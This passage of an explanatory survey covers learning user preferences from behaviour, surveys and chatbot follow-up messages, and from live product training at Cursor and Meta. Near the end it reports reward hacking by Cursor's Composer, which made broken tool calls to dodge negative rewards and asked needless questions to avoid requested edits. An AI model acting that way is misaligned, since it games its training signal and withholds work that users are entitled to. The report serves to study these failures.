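| Participants' own choices | 0.11 |
| Reward model using text only | 0.12 |
| Reward model using text, mouse and gaze | 0.19 |
| Reward model using text and mouse | 0.35 |

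Training on the participants' choices worked surprisingly badly, perhaps because the choices came without any measure of confidence. For a reward model's predictions, the researchers used a different version of DPO that gave more weight to the confident ones. Adding gaze data made the reward model more accurate but the trained models worse. Chang and colleagues suggest that the models learned from noise in the gaze data.

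A developer using this method would have to keep tracking people, because the reward model needs mouse or gaze data as an input and can't score a new answer until someone has read it. Chang and colleagues obtained the participants' consent, stored no video and anonymized the data. They warn that their results may encourage companies to track mouse and eye movements without consent. Companies are more likely to track mouse movements than eye movements, because mouse tracking needs no camera and provided most of the benefit.

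### Watching more than you want to

Even a perfect record of what people saw, read and chose might not show what they want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) describe a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping the host will take it away. If the bowl had contained salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

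Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as having an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each video, the impulsive self may continue to the next one automatically. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, knowing it may not be able to leave when it wants. They call content "moreish" if it often triggers the impulsive self.

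Suppose each video that the user wants to watch is worth 2 to them, and each video also costs 1 in time they could have spent on something else. Videos watched only on impulse cost 1 and are worth nothing. Then

net benefit = (wanted videos × 1) − (impulse videos × 1)

A platform that starts with the first feed below could change it in several ways:

| Feed | Wanted videos | Impulse videos | Session length | Net benefit |
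|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds the user's interest for longer | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| More moreish | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| More moreish still | 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third feeds produce sessions of the same average length, so a platform that measures only session length can't tell them apart. In the last row, a visit would leave the user worse off than not visiting, so the user stops visiting. Engagement would rise steadily and then suddenly fall to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues note that this can happen even if the platform's only goal is its users' wellbeing.

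Engagement can mislead even when nothing is moreish. For example, people might have to watch a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough. Moreish content also isn't always bad. If more moreish content is also more enjoyable, making a feed more moreish may benefit users up to a point and then harm them.

The model treats only the reflective self's preferences as real. Many people would agree in the case of the crisps, but this is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann say every learner needs, and observing more behaviour cannot confirm it. Someone who regrets an evening of videos may have wasted it, or may have enjoyed it and felt guilty afterwards.

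### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared behaviour with people's own judgements. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each. One was the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown the user, chosen by predicting actions such as replying, retweeting or lingering. The other was the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

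Twitter's own experiments had found that its algorithm made people spend more time on the site. But participants liked the tweets it chose only slightly more than the most recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, and they liked the political tweets it chose less, by 0.18. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24), and left readers feeling worse about that side.

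The researchers also simulated a feed that ranked the same 20 or so tweets by what each person said they wanted. It contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's feed, mostly because it removed tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. People's considered answers therefore still showed some partisanship. When the researchers broke ties in favour of the less hostile tweet, the feed became less hostile without increasing exposure to the reader's own side.

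This simulation had very few tweets to choose from, and half of them came from the engagement algorithm. Twitter could have found more civil tweets from the other side, which people might have welcomed. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and rating about 20 tweets in a row may have tired them.

### Using surveys to interpret behaviour

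Surveys are useful mainly because they can clarify what behaviour leaves unclear, such as whether the guest wants more crisps. Their main drawback is that few people answer. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes questionnaire answers as sparse but high-quality, and behaviour as plentiful. Several companies therefore use a few answers to learn how to interpret a large amount of behaviour.

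In January 2026, Meta described how it uses surveys to rank Reels, Facebook's feed of short videos. Each day it picks some viewing sessions at random and asks, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", with answers from 1 to 5. It weights the answers to correct for differences in who receives the survey and who replies. A small model then learns to predict the answers, mostly from the main ranking system's predictions of what users will do, so Meta can estimate how any user would answer about any video. Meta moves videos up or down the feed based on these predicted scores.

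When Meta's earlier rules for inferring people's interests labelled a video a good match, surveyed users agreed only 48.3% of the time. The new model raised this to 63.2%. It also found 66.1% of the good matches, up from 45.4%. In a test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8% and engagement rose by 5.2%.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using this kind of comparison to check whether engagement reflects what people want. If changes that raise engagement also raise satisfaction, as here, engagement is a reasonable guide. If satisfaction falls, the platform should rely on engagement less. A platform could also ask people how long they had wanted to stay and compare that with how long they stayed. These tests don't need many answers, because they only have to show whether a change in behaviour is good or bad for users.

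However, surveys have errors too. Correcting for who replies uses the same principle as weighting clicks. If 4% of heavy users and 1% of occasional users reply, each reply from an occasional user should count four times as much. This weighting doesn't help if, within each group, users who are bored with the app are less likely to reply. People also don't have to act on their answers, so someone may say they want documentaries and never watch one. Behaviour at least shows what people will spend time on, and it covers nearly everyone who uses the product.

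The choice of question matters too. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Retentive Relevance*, compared three questions that Meta asked users in 18 countries, with about 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each. They tested whether the answers helped to predict who would watch videos again the next day:

| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Behaviour and background only | 78.0% |
| Adding whether the video matched the user's interests | 78.2% |
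| Adding whether the video was worth the user's time | 78.0% |
| Adding whether the user expected to return for similar posts | 83.0% |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. When Meta used predicted answers to this question in its ranking for 14 days, people visited very slightly more often and complained less about what they saw.

This makes it the best of the three questions for predicting visits, but not necessarily for measuring what people endorse. "Was this video worth your time?" seems closer to the reflective self's judgement, but it did not help at all. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, returning is better evidence of benefit than staying, because the reflective self decides whether to open the app. But people may also open an app out of habit. Bakhshi and colleagues also say their results cover too short a period to show whether users benefit in the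 long run.

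## Follow-up messages in logged conversations

Few chatbot users answer surveys or press rating buttons, but many write another message, and it often contains a judgement of the previous answer. Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot for a short notice telling tenants that the water will be off on Tuesday. The chatbot writes a full page. The landlord replies that the notice is too long and doesn't give the times, which are 9 to 12. The chatbot writes two sentences that include the times, and the landlord thanks it and asks for a Polish translation.

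A learner can infer that the first notice was poor and the second was good. Unlike a click, the correction also gives the reasons. But while anyone who asks for a short notice wants a short one, the times apply only to this building, and the chatbot could not have known them.

### Finding and sorting the feedback

Developers usually have a language model read each conversation and sort the user's messages. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, used five kinds of feedback from an earlier study:

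- praise;
- a rephrasing, where the user words the same request differently;
- a correction that explains how to fix the answer;
- a complaint that doesn't explain how to fix it;
- a request for something the answer left out.

Everything else, such as a new request, counts as no feedback. The landlord's first reply is a correction, and the second combines praise with a new request.

Even people find this sorting hard. Two of the researchers labelled the same conversations and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Their kappa was 0.60 for the detailed categories and 0.74 when the labels were just positive, negative or neither. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback that people had marked, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback.

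Estimates of how common feedback is also depend on the classifier. Two papers classified messages from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o and found that 43% of follow-up messages were further attempts at the same request. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used the open model gpt-oss-120b and classified only 17% as negative. Both found praise in less than 2%. Neither paper's figures include users who left without sending a follow-up message.

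Praise can also mislead. Liu and colleagues noticed that users tended to praise chatbots for going along with requests the chatbots should have refused. People also say thanks after a failed attempt. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) gave a small language model shopping tasks and retrained it every night on the attempts that a second model classified as successful from a simulated user's reaction. In three of five runs, the second model wrongly classified one to three polite farewells as signs of success on the first day, and the shopping model almost stopped buying.

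Kongsilp then had the second model decide first whether a message was a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, this cut the share of farewells and polite complaints that the second model misread as success from 15.8% to 1.0%. For two weeks, four of five new runs stayed close to a model trained on the true outcomes. But the stricter test accepted only about two examples a day, and by day 60 these runs had lost most of their gains, for reasons Kongsilp could not establish.

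Classifying follow-up messages more accurately doesn't help when the user is mistaken. In a customer-service test, the simulated customers could not see whether the agent had changed their booking. The classifier correctly identified their thanks, but 80% of the conversations it labeled as successes were failures.

### One correction as three training examples

A learner can store the landlord's correction in three ways:

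| Kind of example | What the learner stores |
|---|---|
| Label | The request and the page-long notice, marked "bad" |
| Rewritten answer | The request, with a two-sentence notice that gives the times ranked above the page-long one |
| Graded reward | The request and the page-long notice, with a satisfaction level of 2 out of 4 |

The label is the simplest option. KTO, a training method that needs only a good or bad mark for each answer, makes the chatbot less likely to write the long notice. But the mark doesn't record what was wrong, so the chatbot could learn to avoid a formal tone instead. When Liu and colleagues trained two models on such labels, Mistral-7B improved, while Vicuna-7B stayed about the same on one benchmark and got worse on another.

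A language model revises the long notice using the correction, and DPO then trains the chatbot to prefer the revision. This preference captures both complaints, but the prompt in the training example is the original request, which doesn't give the times, 9 to 12. Training therefore rewards the chatbot for stating times that nobody has given it, which could teach it to make things up. A safer revision would leave the times blank.

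Peng and colleagues grade follow-ups as explicit rejection (1), error correction (2), positive engagement (3) or explicit satisfaction (4), and drop neutral ones. The long notice gets a 2 and the short one a 4. They train a reward model, WildReward, to estimate the probabilities that an answer's level is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The answer's score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities, so probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 give a score of 2.4. WildReward can score answers that no user has commented on.

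The same message can count as approval under one scheme and criticism under another. Suppose the landlord had replied by asking whether tenants should store water. Peng and colleagues treat a relevant question as engagement, so they would label the reply mildly positive. Liu and colleagues could label it negative, as a request for something the answer left out.

### Training on rewritten answers

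Jin and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). They took conversations from 1,268 WildChat users, replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama-3.1-8B, and had Llama revise the answers that users had tried to correct. They also had a language model summarise each user's past conversations into a "persona", which might record that someone likes statistics. They then trained Llama on the revisions using DPO, with the persona in its prompt.

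A second version of RLHI doesn't need feedback on the answer. Llama generates 64 answers to a request, and a reward model that takes the persona as input selects the best and worst as a training pair.

OpenAI's o3 compared the trained models' answers with ChatGPT's original ones. It read each user's earlier conversations and judged which answer that user would prefer:

| Training | Preferred to ChatGPT's answer |
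|---|---|
| None | 32.5% |
| Answers rewritten from scratch | 46.3% |
| Answers rewritten using feedback | 52.0% |
| Best and worst answers chosen without the persona | 47.9% |
| Best and worst answers chosen with the persona | 51.3% |

Rewriting answers without the feedback accounted for about 14 of the 20 points gained. On two standard benchmarks that do not account for the individual user, adding the feedback improved scores by only about one point. In a study, ten people preferred the feedback-trained model to the original Llama 73% of the time, but they did not compare it with the model trained on rewrites made without the feedback.

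The gains also depended on filtering. Jin and colleagues discarded revisions that a reward model scored below the original answer, along with other low-quality examples. Without these filters, the improvement in the users' test fell from 23.4 points to 2.5. Replacing ChatGPT's answers with Llama's probably added some noise, since a user may have complained about a fault that Llama's answer didn't have.

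*Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called UNO, which uses a different filter. A language model turns each user's feedback into rules, such as "keep the notice to two sentences", and revises the answer to follow them. UNO then groups similar requests and has the model predict the rules for each request without seeing the feedback. If the predictions for a group are close to the rules drawn from the feedback, UNO trains the model on that group's revised answers.

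A large difference could mean that the feedback contains something new or that it is noise, and the researchers argue that the model can't distinguish the two cases. In those groups, UNO leaves the main model unchanged and trains a separate critic, which suggests improvements to each draft before the user sees it.

If the researchers' assumptions are right, Bayes' rule gives the share of noise in each group after this sorting. Suppose 30% of logged feedback is noise, and useful feedback is nine times as likely as noise to match the model's guess. Then only 4.5% of the matching feedback is noise. Wang and colleagues assume that noise and new knowledge are equally likely to differ greatly from the guess, so the share of noise in that group stays at about 30%. But the sorting would not catch a bias that users share with the model. If both are biased toward praise, the rule "be more encouraging"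 will match the model's guess.

In tests with simulated users, UNO improved Qwen3-8B on all four groups of tasks, by 0.8 to 3.9 points on a 100-point scale. Applying DPO to all of the same revisions lowered the score on two groups, by 4.0 and 1.8 points, and raised it by about half a point or less on the other two. UNO also beat the alternatives on real WildChat logs, but WildReward scored the responses there, so the result depended on another model's interpretation of user feedback.

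### Training a reward model on follow-ups

For WildReward, Peng and colleagues extracted 186,000 examples from WildChat. Their classifier treated a message as neutral unless it found strong evidence otherwise. To find more positive examples, they relabelled a neutral message as positive if the user had expressed approval within two turns and was still on the same topic. This added about 12,000 examples.

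They also corrected 572 complaints about refusals that the classifier judged to be justified. These made up only 0.3% of the data, but leaving them uncorrected lowered the smaller reward model's accuracy at preferring a proper refusal to a harmful answer from 90% to 29%. However, correcting them lowered its accuracy at preferring a helpful answer to an unnecessary refusal from 97% to 72%. A few consistent errors can have a large effect if they all concern the same kind of request.

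The larger version of WildReward did better than eight conventional reward models on two tests of factual accuracy, one of which also checks whether length and style affect the scores. It did worse than most of them on RewardBench, scoring 86% while the best scored 95%. Training Llama-3.1-8B on WildReward's scores raised its average over six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6, while using a reward model trained on ordinary comparisons raised it to 60.4. Drawing the same amount of data from ten times as many users also produced a better reward model, perhaps because individual habits averaged out.

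### Learning one user's preferences

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains an assistant while people are using it. After each reply, another model reads the user's next message and votes several times on whether the reply was good (+1), bad (−1) or unclear (0). The majority vote becomes the reward. If the message contains a usable correction, the voting model also writes a hint, such as "use two sentences and give the times".

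The assistant is then run again on its reply, with the hint added to its prompt. At each point in the reply, the hint makes some words more likely and others less likely, and training moves the assistant's probabilities without the hint towards those with it. A hint shows which words to change, whereas a vote gives one number for the whole reply. Hints are less common than votes, however, because follow-up messages like "thanks, looks good" don't suggest any changes.

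The researchers tested this with three simulated users: a student whose homework should not look AI-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. They counted the sessions an assistant needed before its first reply satisfied the user three times in a row. When one model served all three users, it needed about 10 sessions with votes and hints, 14 with votes alone and 30 with hints alone. When each user had a separate model, votes and hints together took 15 sessions, about as many as storing notes on the user's preferences without any training. Each simulated user had one fixed wish and always asked for it, so an assistant would probably need more sessions with real users.

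In *UPSHIFT*, Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026) personalise a model without training it. They record the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, for its first answer and for an answer revised after feedback, and subtract one from the other. Averaging these differences over many of a user's conversations gives a direction for that user. Adding a small multiple of this direction to the model's activity while it answers a new question should move the answer towards what the user usually asks for.

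The method relies on the premise that feedback raises satisfaction on average:

average of (satisfaction after the feedback − satisfaction before it) > 0

This allows for individual failures, such as a chatbot misunderstanding a correction. But the premise could be true without revealing a lasting preference. People complain mostly about bad answers, so a second attempt will often be better even if the chatbot ignores the complaint. The averaged direction might then represent "a better answer" rather than anything specific to the user.

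UPSHIFT's results suggest this is part of the explanation. The researchers simulated 40 users from LinkedIn profiles, and another language model judged answers on new topics as each user would. On the smaller of two models, the best setting raised the Elo rating by 241 points, equivalent to winning about 80% of comparisons with the unmodified model. Using a person's own direction instead of someone else's added 32 to 105 points, depending on the model and settings, equivalent to winning 55% to 65% of comparisons. Much of the gain may therefore come from changes that most of these users wanted.

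Evidence from real conversations is mixed. Liu and colleagues took logs from a site where people test chatbots and used a reward model to compare the chatbot's answers before and after a complaint. The second answer scored higher in 58% of cases when the reward model was given the complaint, but in only 25% when it was given just the original request. A reward model's scores can differ from users' own judgments, but the 25% figure is a reason to doubt UPSHIFT's premise, which concerns satisfaction with the answer to the original request.

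### Whether the feedback is too noisy to train on

Liu and colleagues also tested directly whether the content of feedback is useful for training. They took 20,000 requests that had drawn negative feedback from each of two sets of logs. GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of the chatbots in the logs, answered each request twice, once from scratch and once using the user's feedback. They then trained two small models to imitate one set of answers or the other. A language model scored the results on MT-Bench, which has short questions written by researchers, and on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users:

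| Trained model and source of requests | MT-Bench, from scratch | MT-Bench, with feedback | WildBench, from scratch | WildBench, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, chatbot-testing site | 6.5 | 6.7 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna-7B, WildChat | 6.4 | 6.9 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral-7B, chatbot-testing site | 5.9 | 5.9 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral-7B, WildChat | 5.8 | 6.3 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Feedback improved results in three of four cases on MT-Bench and worsened them in all four on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows those requests less closely. For example, a model that has learned to add times to every notice would add them even when the request specifies exactly what to include.

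Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the feedback is useful and the evaluations are at fault. They had a large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) revise flawed answers with and without feedback. Some answers contained errors that the researchers had planted, such as a reversed condition in a piece of code, and others came from real conversations. A stronger model then checked whether each revision had dealt with the problem described in the feedback:

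| Model and source of the flawed answers | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, planted errors | 86% | 96% |
| Small model, planted errors | 43% | 78% |
| Large model, real conversations | 70% | 89% |
| Small model, real conversations | 26% | 53% |

In a smaller test with planted errors, just telling the small model that something was wrong raised its success rate from 49% to 60%. Naming the problem raised it to 66%, and explaining the fix raised it to 81%.

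Yet when a model judge compared the two revisions side by side, it often preferred the one made without feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at the cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem. For planted errors, the judge chose that revision 55% of the time for the large model and 81% for the small one. For real conversations, the figures were 34% and 54%. Ties counted as failures, so the judge didn't necessarily choose the unfixed answer in the other 66% of the large model's cases.

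The planted errors are good evidence that the judge is biased. When two answers differed only in the planted error, a model judge chose the correct one at least 97% of the time. It was much less reliable when the revisions also differed in other ways, and revisions made without feedback contained a larger share of style changes. Judges also tended to miss errors they could not fix without feedback. As a judge, Gemini 3 Flash was right 88% of the time on problems it had fixed without feedback and 72% of the time on problems it had fixed only with feedback.

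In real conversations, the judge's preference is harder to call a mistake, because the judge saw the original request but not the feedback. A judge that had only the landlord's first message might reasonably mark down a notice that gave times the message didn't mention. Liu and colleagues found that their reward model preferred the answer written with feedback to the one written from scratch in only 19% of cases when it couldn't see the feedback, and in 48% when it could. Missing information therefore explains much of the preference for answers written from scratch, though the model was still about evenly split when it saw the feedback.

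The success rates on real conversations should also be treated with caution. The checking model judged whether each revision had addressed the feedback, but only one of the two revisions came from a model that had read the feedback, so that revision was almost certain to have some advantage. Feedback on planted errors is always right, but real users can be wrong, and a chatbot that gives in to a mistaken complaint still counts as a success. Don-Yehiya and colleagues accept that the measure is only an approximation for real conversations.

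The checking model and human annotators agreed closely on planted errors (kappa 0.81) but much less on 63 revisions from real conversations (kappa 0.24). If each called 60% of those revisions successful, which is about the average of the four rates, a kappa of 0.24 means they agreed 64% of the time, compared with 52% by chance. Random mistakes by the checking model would make the benefit of feedback look too small. But if the model tends to accept any answer that visibly responds to a complaint, such as one that opens with "Here is a shorter version", the benefit will look too large. Kappa alone doesn't show which is happening.

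The results also cover only 47.9% of the feedback, because before the test a language model removed any that would not apply to every user with the same request, such as a wish for a vegan version of a recipe. A human annotator agreed with 86% of the decisions checked. Liu and colleagues did not remove such personal requests, so some of the harm they found may have come from teaching a model to give everyone what particular users had wanted.

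The two studies also differ in what they tested. Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed that feedback helps a model repair a given answer, but they did not train a model. Liu and colleagues trained models on revisions from a model strong enough to fix many of the original problems without feedback. The feedback therefore added less, just as it helped the large model less than the small one in the later study. RLHI comes closest to combining the two approaches, since it trained on filtered revisions and did better with feedback than without. However, the improvement appeared mainly when the judge was given the user's history.

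To settle the dispute, researchers would need to remove personal requests and then train copies of one model on different revisions of the same answers. One copy would learn from revisions made without feedback, another from revisions made with the user's feedback, and a third, the control, from revisions made with feedback from a different conversation. The control would show whether the content of the feedback matters or whether any prompt to try again has the same effect.

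The test should use new requests from other users, and subject experts or automatic checks should count the errors. If the copy trained on real feedback made fewer errors but a model judge still ranked it lower, the problem would be the evaluation. If it did not make fewer errors, the feedback would be too noisy to improve general answers, at least with current ways of extracting it. Personal requests would need a separate test, in which the same users return with new requests and judge the answers themselves.

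## Training on signals from live products

Researchers who work from old logs can't see how the same users would respond to a revised model. A company that runs the product can release the revised model, see users' responses within hours and use them to revise it again. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, and Meta have each described how they do this, but outsiders can't check their results without the logs.

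SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026). Cursor's code editor, also called Cursor, was renamed Grok Build in November, according to Bonifacic (2026). The work described here predates the renaming.

### The loop step by step

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the loop for Composer, a model that reads a programmer's files, runs commands and edits code:

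1. Cursor releases the current version of the model to users.
2. The editor records what users do in response, such as keeping an edit or complaining about it.
3. Software turns billions of tokens (fragments of words and code) from these interactions into rewards.
4. Training adjusts the model to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely.
5. Cursor runs the new version through fixed tests, including its own CursorBench, to catch any serious decline.
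6. If the results are good, the new version replaces the old one, and the loop starts again.

One round takes about five hours, so users may get several versions of Composer in a day. In step 3, Cursor has to decide what each action shows about the user's preferences. A mistake there affects the next version of the model, which influences the behaviour the editor records in the following round.

Cursor also trains Composer in simulated coding environments, which work well because a computer is easy to imitate. Training on live interactions avoids having to simulate users, who are much harder to imitate, though Cursor still has to interpret what users' actions mean.

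### When a code suggestion is worth showing

Cursor first used this kind of training for Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion that the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, because it runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor. Wrong suggestions are distracting, and sometimes the code so far doesn't contain enough information to predict the next edit, so the model has to learn when to show nothing.

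One solution is a separate filter. In 2022, Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot, a rival product, calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. It hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Jackson and colleagues instead trained Tab itself to hold back. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

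0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion therefore raises the expected reward only if the user is more than 25% likely to accept it. A suggestion with a 10% chance loses 0.15 on average, and one with a 40% chance gains 0.15. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and the possibility of jumping to another part of the code and making more suggestions there.

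These numbers are based on the assumption that one accepted suggestion makes up for three rejected ones. A company that thought interruptions were more harmful could set rewards of 0.6 and −0.4, which would raise the threshold to 40%. The log records how often people accept suggestions but not how much a rejected one bothers them, so someone has to choose the threshold.

Random errors also do more damage here than in comparisons, where they don't change which answer ranks first. Suppose users accept 10% of suggestions by reflex, whatever they contain, and otherwise accept only useful ones. A suggestion with a 17% chance of being useful then has a 25% chance of being accepted, so the model will show suggestions that fall well short of the intended standard. Even deliberate acceptance doesn't always mean a suggestion is correct, because fixing a nearly correct one can be quicker than typing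 the code from scratch.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Suppose the old model had made 1,000 suggestions and users had accepted 300. The new one would make 790, of which users would accept about 303, so rejections would fall from 700 to about 487. On these figures, the model mainly learned to avoid suggestions that users would have rejected.

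GitHub trains Copilot's next-edit model without using acceptances as the reward. A large reasoning model grades each suggestion against written criteria, which GitHub's staff revise as they find new kinds of unhelpful edit. User behaviour matters at the end, in A/B tests, which give the old and new versions to different groups of users. Nearly thirty candidates failed to earn a release in one summer. The table compares the two products' results, with the last column calculated from the other two on the assumption that people in both groups did the same amount of editing:

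| Update | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot, first update | +18% | +10% | +30% |
| Copilot, second update | −19% | +23% | 0% |
| Copilot, third update | −25% | +27% | −4% |

Copilot's second and third updates look similar to Tab's. The products started from different models, so the comparison isn't fair, but Tab's figures alone don't show that live rewards work better than a good grader.

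GitHub also found that programmers disagree about how readily the model should offer suggestions. Some complained that it interrupted them, while others wanted suggestions immediately and continuously. A single threshold can suit only some programmers, however accurately the model predicts acceptance.

### Why data from the current model matter

Tab learns by a policy gradient method. The method lets the model vary its behaviour, then makes each action more likely if it earned a positive reward and less likely if it earned a negative one. It relies on a theorem that gives the direction in which to adjust the model:

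direction that raises average reward = average of (reward × direction that raises the log probability of the action)

Cursor can estimate the right-hand side from its logs, which record the suggestions the model showed and whether users accepted them. But the average has to be over the actions of the model being adjusted. Data that meet this condition are called "on-policy". Once training changes the model, the existing logs are no longer on-policy, because they record the actions of the previous version.

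Suppose in a given situation yesterday's model offered a long completion 90% of the time and a short one 10% of the time, and today's model does the reverse. Of 1,000 records from yesterday, only about 100 concern the short completion. A learner that trains on all 1,000 records unchanged will mostly discourage long completions, which today's model already rarely offers.

Weighting can correct for this in principle, as it does for the position of search results. Each record of a short completion would count nine times, and each record of a long one would count as a ninth. But the result would then depend almost entirely on the 100 records of short completions, and by the usual formula for effective sample size, the full set would be only as informative as about 120 fresh records.

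Cursor therefore collects new data after every update. For Tab, releasing a version and gathering enough responses for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Jackson and colleagues add that the signal for Composer is noisy and needs large batches, even with on-policy data. They also say that older data would make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Even fresh data don't show whether a user would have welcomed a suggestion that Tab didn't make, because the reward for showing nothing is 0 either way. If the model stops making suggestions altogether in some situation, the log will contain no evidence that it should start again.

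### Composer's results

Acceptance at the moment of a suggestion is a weak test of code that has to keep working, and for Composer, Cursor also looked at what happened afterwards. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, live training produced these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The model's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

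An edit that users keep is better evidence than one they only accept at first, though they may keep it because nobody has noticed a fault in it. Faster answers could also explain some of the fall in complaints.

Jackson and colleagues don't give the starting rates, the number of users or the margins of error. If users complained in 10% of sessions and the 3.13% is a proportional change, the new rate would be 9.7%. A test would need roughly 150,000 sessions in each group to reliably detect a difference that small. A product with many users can collect that many sessions quickly, but an academic study could not.

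### Two ways Composer avoided bad rewards

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Jackson and colleagues consider it a particular risk in live training, because the model can exploit a flaw anywhere in the system that collects data, turns it into signals and calculates the reward.

Composer often has to call a tool, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by making invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

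Suppose success earns a reward of 1, failure earns −1, and the model has a 20% chance of success on a hard task. A real attempt then earns −0.6 on average. A broken call earns the equivalent of 0, because its example is discarded and doesn't affect training. Training makes real attempts at hard tasks less likely, and the probability they lose goes to the model's other possible outputs, including broken calls. Broken calls can therefore become more likely without ever being rewarded. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping these examples and counting them as negative. If a broken call also earns −1, a real attempt has the higher average reward.

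In the other case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, which made the fault harder to recognise. But because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, and without a correction the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function until the rate of editing stabilised.

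Jackson and colleagues don't say what they changed, but a small penalty for each question would have this kind of effect. Suppose the model gets a reward of 1 for an edit the user keeps, −1 for an edit the user doesn't keep, and 0 for a question. Editing is then better than asking only if the user is more than 50% likely to keep the edit. If a question instead gets −0.2, the threshold falls to 40%. As with Tab, someone has to decide how cautious the model should be.

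Tab's reward also gives 0 for avoiding a risk, which produces the restraint Cursor wanted, but the same structure let Composer avoid work that users had asked it to do.

### Whether real users make hacking harder to sustain

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also makes it harder for a model to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and object when the model doesn't do it. Cursor can then use each attempted hack to find and fix problems with the reward.

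This is plausible for failures that users notice. A programmer who gets a broken tool call or a third unnecessary question will probably complain or give up, and Cursor can release a fix within hours. A developer who relies on a fixed set of simulated tasks might not learn about the problem until much later.

But the two examples give the argument only limited support. In both, the reward failed to penalise the behaviour even though the model was interacting with real users. Users may have supplied the evidence, but Cursor's staff noticed the excessive questions only by monitoring a separate measure, how often the model made edits. They fixed both flaws by changing how the system treated the data.

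Jackson and colleagues write that if the reward "truly captures what users want", then increasing it leads to a better model by definition. That is true, but a reward that met this condition could not be hacked. The difficult cases are those in which users are satisfied but mistaken. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If the code passes a quick check and fails two months later, the log may record a success, and training will favour more code of the same kind. The remaining users may also be a misleading sample, since people who give up on the product stop providing feedback.

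Longer tasks may help with some of this. Jackson and colleagues expect models to work in the background for hours, so that users respond less often but judge a finished result instead of a single edit. But one verdict on hundreds of steps doesn't show which step went wrong. For the later Composer 2.5, Cursor addressed one such error, a call to a nonexistent tool, by training on a hint, much as OpenClaw-RL does. The hint listed the available tools and applied only to the step that went wrong.

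### Meta's predictions of what users will do

Code at least has to run, which limits how far a satisfied programmer can be mistaken. Meta's AI characters have no such test. In CharacterFlywheel, the project in which Meta also compared one annotator's label with three, the stated goal was to increase engagement, measured in two ways:

- Breadth is the share of days on which the average user engages with the characters.
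- Depth is the amount of engagement, such as messages sent, per person who engages at all.

Depth can rise because less active people leave. If one person sends 100 messages and another sends 10, the average is 55. If the second person leaves, the average rises to 100 but breadth falls, so the two measures need to be read together.

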